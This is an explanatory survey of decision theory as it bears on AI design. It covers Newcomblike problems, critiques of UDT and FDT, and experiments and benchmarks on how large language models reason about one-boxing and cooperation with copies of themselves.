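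Suppose a machine facing Newcomb's problem assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person deciding in favour of the evidential calculation and 0.3 to the causal one. Taking one box is better by 979,000 under the evidential calculation and worse by 1,000 under the causal one. The average advantage is 0.7 × 979,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 685,000, so the machine takes one box without having settled which calculation is right. Averaging assumes that the person's two possible judgements would use the same scale, which the proposal doesn't guarantee.

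One objection is that the person would have to understand all the consequences of each action, which might be beyond even an idealised process of reflection. Christiano answers that the process only needs to be as wise as the machine. If an action has a good consequence that the machine can't foresee, the machine couldn't have chosen the action for that reason anyway. He also thinks U′ may be easier to define than U, because whole worlds are vast and strange, while actions are "close to home".

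Soares and Fallenstein reply that delegation is itself a decision, and that one must trust the machine to carry it out well. To work out which decision theory people would have wanted, the machine needs a procedure for deciding what to investigate and what to do in the meantime. If the designers use CDT as a temporary procedure, they still have to specify what counts as the machine's action, which policies are available to it and what counts as an observation.

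Christiano's formula partly answers this, because investigating further is also an action that the person could judge. But he accepts that a successful machine will have to reason about the effects of its actions somehow. His proposal doesn't provide an algorithm for that reasoning, though it avoids committing people to a philosophical definition.

Christiano also raises a difficulty. A very capable machine probably won't calculate a value for every action and pick the highest. It may be built from many parts, and "maximise E[U(w)]" might be a useful principle for making them work together, but it is unclear whether "maximise E[U′(a)]" could do the same. He considers this difficulty the best reason to study decision theory now, but he thinks the case is weaker than people often assume, and he isn't convinced that delegation is impossible.

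### Whether a precise theory would guide real systems

Other critics doubt that the research, part of a wider Machine Intelligence Research Institute programme on the theory of embedded agents, would affect real machines at all. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, find that its supporters make quite different claims for it. Some claim only that it produces useful by-products. Others think that nobody can make advanced AI safe while confused about what an agent is, and compare the attempt to building a moon rocket before calculus was invented. The most ambitious hope for a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from scratch, or even to predict what any agent will do, including those that engineers have trained without understanding how they work.

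Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory on top of it. They offer economics as a possible example, to the extent that economists have derived inflation and recessions from individual preferences by way of trade and markets. An imprecise theory is more like a good analogy, useful for the case at hand but unable to support further theory.

Sceptics doubt that rational choice has a precise theory of this kind. Even if one exists, researchers would have to find it, understand it in depth and apply it to machine learning before engineers build powerful systems by other methods. If each step had a 50% chance of success, given success in the earlier ones, the plan would have a one in eight chance of working. The sceptics find the last step especially doubtful because engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them line by line.

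The older decision theories have had practical uses. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT-style causal reasoning is standard in statistics and economics, and that many AI systems use it implicitly in "decision networks", which are diagrams of how choices and chance events lead to utility. This suggests that a better theory could be useful too, but these methods became standard while philosophers were still arguing about Newcomb's problem, so useful engineering evidently doesn't require a complete theory.

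Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, isn't optimistic about a definitive solution, but his reasons for the research don't depend on building a correct agent. Rice and Manheim quote his hope of better understanding AI failures "due to flawed decision procedures implemented in or by AI". For example, someone who knows that a CDT agent would pay to avoid a patch can test for that flaw without knowing which theory is right. Dai also values the research for its bearing on other intellectual puzzles and on the foundations of human rationality. He doesn't argue that it is more important than other AI safety work, which makes his position easier to defend but less useful to anyone deciding what to fund.

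### What language models know about decision theory

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, is more likely than a person to face Newcomblike problems, because many copies of it run at the same time and its developers can test in advance how it will respond to a situation. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to measure how such models reason about these problems. In their tests, models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to favour taking one box.

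The current version of the question set, DTBench, has two parts, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The first contains 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, about situations in which someone predicts what the model will do or the model meets near copies of itself. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, answered 98% of them correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

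The other 130 questions ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. They have no agreed answers, so they don't count towards the score. A model can therefore score almost perfectly by calculating what each theory recommends, whether or not it follows the right one.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that greater capability was correlated with attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests.

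These results give little information about whether a model prefers EDT or FDT, because the two theories agree on most of the questions. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, after setting aside some whose wording confounds the score. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so the model departed from both. In one of these, which resembles the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking.

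Models also tend to take one box in informal tests. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a post from early 2026, put Newcomb's problem to seven leading models, and all seven took one box. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate puzzle about probability.) The six that answered the smoking problem all chose to smoke, and this combination of answers looks like FDT. The models may have learned these answers from online writing or from human raters who preferred them.

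The post then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. Only two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. The post suggests that models that switch were not reasoning from principle, but an agent that followed EDT or FDT would also switch unless the predictor was right more than 99.95% of the time. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is worth 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99 under EDT, and both are worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01. FDT gives the same values. Grok did this calculation, found that both boxes were worth more, and still took one, which looks more like a habit of one-boxing than the application of a theory.

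The post reports only a few answers from each model, some from accounts that may have stored personal preferences. An earlier informal test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, also found that models take one box. However, its pilot results suggested that they are less willing to cooperate with a copy, even though the two problems have a similar structure.

### Cooperation with a similar model

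Kundu and colleagues tested choices of this second type more systematically. They had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, told each how similar the other player was on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten responses per model at each score. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores. The older GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

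The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. They nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would act as they did, which leaves open what the other player does otherwise. With the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier, a model that assumes the other player otherwise defects should cooperate if the score is above 50%. If it assumes the other player otherwise takes the opposite action, the threshold is 75%, as in the earlier game against an imperfect copy. The models usually assumed defection, but sometimes the opposite action.

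Kundu and colleagues also used this reasoning to define an equilibrium. Suppose all players start with the same strategy s. A player considering a switch to s′ assumes that each other player will also switch with probability b, and will otherwise keep to s. Then s is an equilibrium if no switch would benefit her on this assumption. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, as in a causal reading of the arrow. If b is 1, s must be the strategy that is best for everyone when everyone follows it. With the payoffs above, mutual defection is an equilibrium when b is at most 0.5, and mutual cooperation when b is at least 0.5.

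This decision hypothetical is precise and has a single adjustable number, a score that someone has to supply. The models cooperated about as much whichever test the score was based on, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A model that reasons this way can cooperate with a real copy, but anyone who can get it to accept a false score can exploit it.

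### Training a model towards CDT

A model's reading of the arrow can also change as a side effect of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a post from August 2026, describes an experiment in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other lost 1.

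The training produced 16 responses to each prompt and graded each one by its average score against the other 15. It then made responses with above-average grades more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, for an average of (7 − 8) / 15 = −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, for an average of 16 / 15 = 1.07. The training therefore makes defection more likely, even though all 16 responses would average 1 point if they cooperated and 0 if they defected.

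The grading evaluates each response while holding the other 15 fixed, which is a causal hypothetical. If it had scored each response against a copy that made the same choice, cooperating would have earned 1 and defecting 0, and training would have strengthened cooperation. The points for each outcome would have been the same under both methods, so this is an example of Soares and Fallenstein's claim about optimization targets in a working system.

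The effect also appeared outside the game. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before training to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, it answered "yes" in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

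The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. Its design made the effect as easy as possible to observe, and developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on games that copy the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. Training with many interacting agents may push models towards CDT less strongly than the experiment did, but developers may do far more of it. They could perhaps reverse the effect by training a model towards the decision theory they want, but they would first need to know which one that is.

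## What would count as a solution

Developers who want to train a model towards the right decision theory also need a way to recognise it. Soares and Fallenstein propose the most demanding standard: a procedure that takes a description of any environment and of an agent in it, and returns the best action available to that agent. Even if no computer could run this procedure, it would define the best action, and engineers could judge practical methods by how closely they approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein think anyone who can't formally state what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build a machine that looks for it.

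"Any environment" includes environments with several agents and those where the agent has no clear boundary. No existing proposal meets this standard. Proof-based UDT has the right form, since its inputs are programs for the environment and the agent, but it returns "Med" for the program that always outputs "Low". It also needs a list of possible policies as an additional input.

Some simple worlds don't even fit its format. *Another attempt to explain UDT* includes among its open problems a world in which action A pays 5 dollars, action B pays 10, and the agent gets an extra dollar if anyone ever proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. B is clearly better by 5 dollars. But a program that calculates the payment by searching for such a proof runs forever if there isn't one, so it never returns a utility.

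### Weaker standards

Published lists of desiderata are less demanding, but people disagree about what belongs on them. One list includes good third-person counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if some other agent acted differently. It also includes sensible behaviour in exotic worlds with time travel or infinite computing power, though its author thought this didn't matter much. A reader doubted that third-person counterfactuals were important, and argued that exotic worlds might matter more than ordinary ones because they might contain so much more of value.

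Another option is to prove that a theory does well in a restricted class of problems. Benson-Tilsen's theorem about search order does this for agents with a halting oracle. Logical induction is an encouraging precedent, because Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the impossible demand of avoiding every Dutch book with a weaker one and proved that a program can meet it. A comparable result in decision theory would have to cover the disputed problems, because a theorem that covered only problems like the student's exam would support EDT, CDT and FDT equally.

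One could also require a theory to be reflectively stable, meaning that it endorses itself. Skyrms called such a theory "self-recommending". CDT is not reflectively stable. Reflective stability is not enough by itself, because a program with the rule "never change this program" has it even if the program's other choices are bad.

### Who ends up richer

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem often ask those who take both why they aren't rich. Lewis's "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) answers that the problem is set up to reward people who choose irrationally. The opaque box was already empty when the two-boxer chose, so she never had a chance at the million and would have got nothing by taking only that box.

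Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward bad reasoning. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only the agents that follow it. Those agents get rich, but the theory is still bad because it does badly almost everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one can't dismiss a new theory by saying that a problem rewards bad reasoning without first showing that the theory is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They add that the alphabetical predictor rewards a method of deciding, while Newcomb's rewards a decision, so an agent who predictably takes one box gets the million whatever her method.

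They apply the test to an agent who faces both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. If she takes one box and smokes, she gets 990,000 + 1,000 = 991,000 on average, leaving aside her health, which smoking doesn't affect. She would get 990,000 under EDT and 12,000 under CDT. She could therefore do better than either older theory by following EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion. But she would need a rule for when to switch, and that rule would be a third theory.

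Defenders of EDT used the test against CDT, but it also counts against EDT in the blackmail and red-light problems. In 2019 the philosopher Ian Wells described another case in which EDT does worse than some versions of CDT.

### Fair problems

No theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader could always pay a million dollars to everyone who doesn't follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict the test to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or for what they would do in a different problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

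This would be a strong claim if it had a precise meaning, but they admit in a footnote that they can't define fairness. Let Fiona be an agent who follows FDT. Someone runs a copy of Fiona, asks both the copy and a player to choose left or right, and fines the player 100 dollars if the choices match. If Fiona is the player, she always matches her copy, so she pays. A CDT agent who can work out what the copy will do picks the other side and pays nothing.

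The fine depends only on the player's choice, so the game is fair by the informal definition, but it seems unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should be compared with a CDT agent who plays against a copy of himself, and he would lose too. They don't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another, or whether a corresponding problem always exists.

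An alternative, banning every problem that contains a copy of a particular agent, would also exclude ordinary games in which another player happens to be Fiona. The informal definition can also exclude ordinary interactions. In Slepnev's number game, the human writes 9 because he has heard that UDT agents are good predictors. A defender of UDT could call the game unfair because the human responds to a reputation rather than a choice, but people often respond to one another's reputations.

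### Whether the test is circular

The test also has to establish how an agent would have done under another theory, and the rival theories disagree about that. Suppose Carl, a CDT agent, takes both boxes against a perfect predictor and leaves with 1,000 dollars. He says that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that he would have left with a million. Each answer follows from a different reading of the arrow, so neither can show that its reading is correct.

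We could avoid the hypothetical by comparing the actual average winnings of people who took one box with those of people who took both. But EDT tells an agent to choose the action with the higher average, and a causal theorist objects that the two groups' boxes held different amounts. We could also run each theory as a program and see which earns more. The programs' earnings are a matter of fact, but they depend on whether we install each program before or after the predictor examines the agent.

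Some comparisons have the same result on every reading of the arrow. For example, everyone agrees that the buyer who pays to cancel Tuesday's sale would have lost nothing by declining both offers. A proof that agents following a theory never accept a sure loss they could have avoided would support that theory without assuming any one reading, although the same might be provable of other theories.

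### Problems that nobody could face

Demski argues that some decision problems are wrongly posed. Philosophers usually describe a problem by giving an agent some beliefs and options and asking what she should do. Demski calls this a decision point. He thinks a decision problem should also specify what happens when someone puts a given decision procedure into it. What happens may depend on what the procedure would do in any situation, even one that never arises, but not on the procedure's code. We can then test whether the problem is "calibrated" for the procedure, meaning that the beliefs in the story would be true of an agent who followed it.

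The smoking lesion fails this test. Its statistics can't hold among EDT agents, who all refrain, or among CDT agents, who all smoke. Suppose 500 people in 1,000 have the lesion and everyone follows CDT. About 500 of the 1,000 smokers get cancer, but the problem's premise is that 99% of smokers do. This makes the problem poor evidence for or against either theory, and the extra 1,000 that FDT gains over EDT means little. The stock-market blackmail is better evidence, because an agent that would pay does get the message only when there is no scandal.

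Lewis had already rejected a restriction like this. He accepted that a fully rational agent, who knows her own mind, would never face some of these problems, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Demski replies that someone who designs an agent doesn't add flaws on purpose. But he accepts that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and he would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent will learn.

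How calibration is defined also affects the case for updating. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor considers what the agent would do if she saw a full box, even though she may never see one. Demski prefers a version of calibration in which beliefs don't have to match the frequencies for observations that never occur, so the problem is well posed and UDT does best. A stricter version also counts occasions that the predictor only imagines. An agent who sees a full box must then allow that she may be imaginary, so even an agent who updates has a reason to take one box. Demski thinks the looser version is more general, though he isn't certain.

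Under his definition, UDT has an optimal policy for each calibrated problem, but the agent needs the right prior to find it, and the problem doesn't supply one. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those plus causal information. The definition also doesn't settle what is fair. The game against Fiona's copy satisfies it, because the person who runs the game can use a copy of Fiona without reading the player's code.

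### Dai's list

In 2023 Wei Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He listed seven problems that it had exposed or left open:

- UDT has no place for selfish values, because its utility function scores whole worlds and can't refer to "me".
- Commitment races also arise over who stops calculating first, and nobody knows how to make logical updatelessness work.
- UDT turns disputes about what to infer from one's own existence into differences in preference, which may not be right.
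- A few CDT agents do better than the UDT agents around them.
- Games are more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that an agent knows its own source code, but people don't know theirs.
- Logical counterfactuals have no agreed definition.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* had listed three of these problems more than a decade earlier: the success of CDT agents, the agent that simulates its predictor, and a version of Slepnev's number game.

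Selfish values cause trouble when someone copies an agent, because beforehand she may care equally about both future copies, but afterwards each cares only about itself. Kosoy claims that it is always sensible to commit to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is irrational in the same way as impatience that one later regrets. This proposes what selfish people should want, without proving that UDT can represent what they do want. Kosoy also acknowledges that her theory of such agents is hard to apply to people. One way of applying it would imply that only the best-off of several copies matters, which she dislikes.

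The Sleeping Beauty problem illustrates the point about preferences. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she may pay c dollars for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, always buying is worth 0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c, so she should pay up to 67 cents. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, it is worth 0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.5 − c, so she should pay up to 50 cents. On this view, philosophers who argue about whether her probability of tails is 2/3 or 1/2 would be arguing about what she cares about. Dai knows of no good reason to think this is wrong, but he notes that it replaces a problem about probability with one about ethics, and ethical problems rarely get solved.

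Dai's case of the successful CDT agents is the most damaging to UDT. Suppose that 90% of a population follow UDT and the rest follow CDT, that nobody can tell which is which, and that pairs chosen at random play the prisoner's dilemma once. If the UDT agents cooperate, each gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. But each CDT agent gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A CDT agent in this population has no reason to adopt UDT, which weakens the argument that agents of every kind would want to become updateless.

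Some of Dai's readers think this only shows that agents benefit from looking trustworthy and cheating. One added that a small minority of UDT agents with a distinguishing mark could defect in the same way. Dai answered that the advantage isn't symmetrical, since a few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing. Kosoy proposed a theory of "haggling", in which agents start with high demands and lower them until some group can secure what its members ask for. Under this theory, three identical agents would cooperate, but three different ones might not. She corrected some of her claims during the discussion and described the work as unpublished, so the theory is a promising sketch but not yet a solution.

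She also argued that no solution can always get at least as much as every rival theory. In the game between two drivers, a rock on the accelerator always goes straight, and any sensible driver who meets it swerves, which gives the rock 10. If one ideal theory determined a single outcome for every game, two drivers who followed it would have to get the same amount, at most 5 each on average. The rock therefore gets more against a driver who follows the theory than a second follower would.

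The problem about source code matters most for human decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. CDT agents stay at home unless they already expect the others to vote, while FDT agents vote because they expect the others to reason alike. People can't prove that they reason alike, but a rough guess may be enough. If each of the other nine independently follows the same reasoning with probability s, and otherwise stays at home, voting is worthwhile when s⁹ × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or when s is above about 46%. A rough guess is less useful when the threshold is 75%, as in the prisoner's dilemma against an imperfect copy. UDT doesn't provide a way to estimate s.

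There has been less progress on the logical problems. Demski's later proposals for logical updatelessness need someone to choose which facts count as corrections to the prior, or how to divide the prior into hypotheses. Taylor has suggested using linear logic for logical counterfactuals. In linear logic, drawing a conclusion from a premise uses up the premise. One reader found this suggestion compelling. Taylor now thinks her earlier idea, that a robot that acted differently would have had different source code, works less well than she had believed. A definition that needed no special rules to handle the two bills, the troll's bridge and the program that outputs "Low" would be strong evidence of progress.

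### Whether there is a definition to find

Sceptics think no such definition exists. They see our sense of what would have happened as a mix of experience and instinct, like our sense of how many grains of sand make a heap. They think it works well in familiar cases, but that any precise version of it will fail somewhere. Soares and Fallenstein themselves say it isn't clear that questions about logical counterfactuals are meaningful.

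Every definition so far works in some cases and fails in others, which fits this view but would also fit slow progress towards a definition. "Can be calculated by following rules" was also a loose everyday idea until the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Turing gave very different definitions that turned out to be equivalent. Similar agreement between independent definitions of the arrow would be strong evidence against the sceptics, while a proof that no definition can meet a few requirements that nearly everyone accepts would be strong evidence for them.

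Other sceptics expect the problem to disappear once we assume realistic agents, who know little about themselves. This assumption helps with division by zero, but the agent in the cosmic-ray example is uncertain about her choice and still chooses badly.

### Different questions, or divided confidence

Pluralists think the decision theories don't conflict because they answer different questions. MacAskill holds that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Cole Wyeth similarly separates the theory of actions from the theories of policies and agents. Pluralism, like the view of policies as commitments, explains much of the dispute over counterfactual mugging.

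Demski objects that an agent's decisions belong together because they serve a common purpose, and that an agent whose right acts undo her right policies is working against herself. Pluralism also leaves some disagreements unresolved. EDT and CDT give opposite advice about a single act in Newcomb's problem, and someone who has to choose can't follow both. The pluralist's case would be stronger if each question had one accepted answer, but no question about actions in Newcomblike problems has one yet.

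An agent could also divide her confidence between the theories and take the act with the highest average value, weighted by that confidence, as in Christiano's proposal. With the same figures for Newcomb's problem, she should take one box if her confidence in EDT is above 1,000 / 980,000, or about 0.1%. Someone who is 99.8% sure of CDT would therefore still take one box, contrary to CDT.

Many people would welcome that result, but the smoking lesion has the same numbers, so the same person would give up a harmless pleasure because of a 0.2% chance that EDT is right and the tickle defence is wrong. The average gives the most influence to the theory on which the most is at stake. An agent could limit that influence, for example by following the theory she finds most probable, but then the 0.2% chance would never matter, however much was at stake. She would have to choose between these rules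 without knowing which decision theory to use to make that choice.
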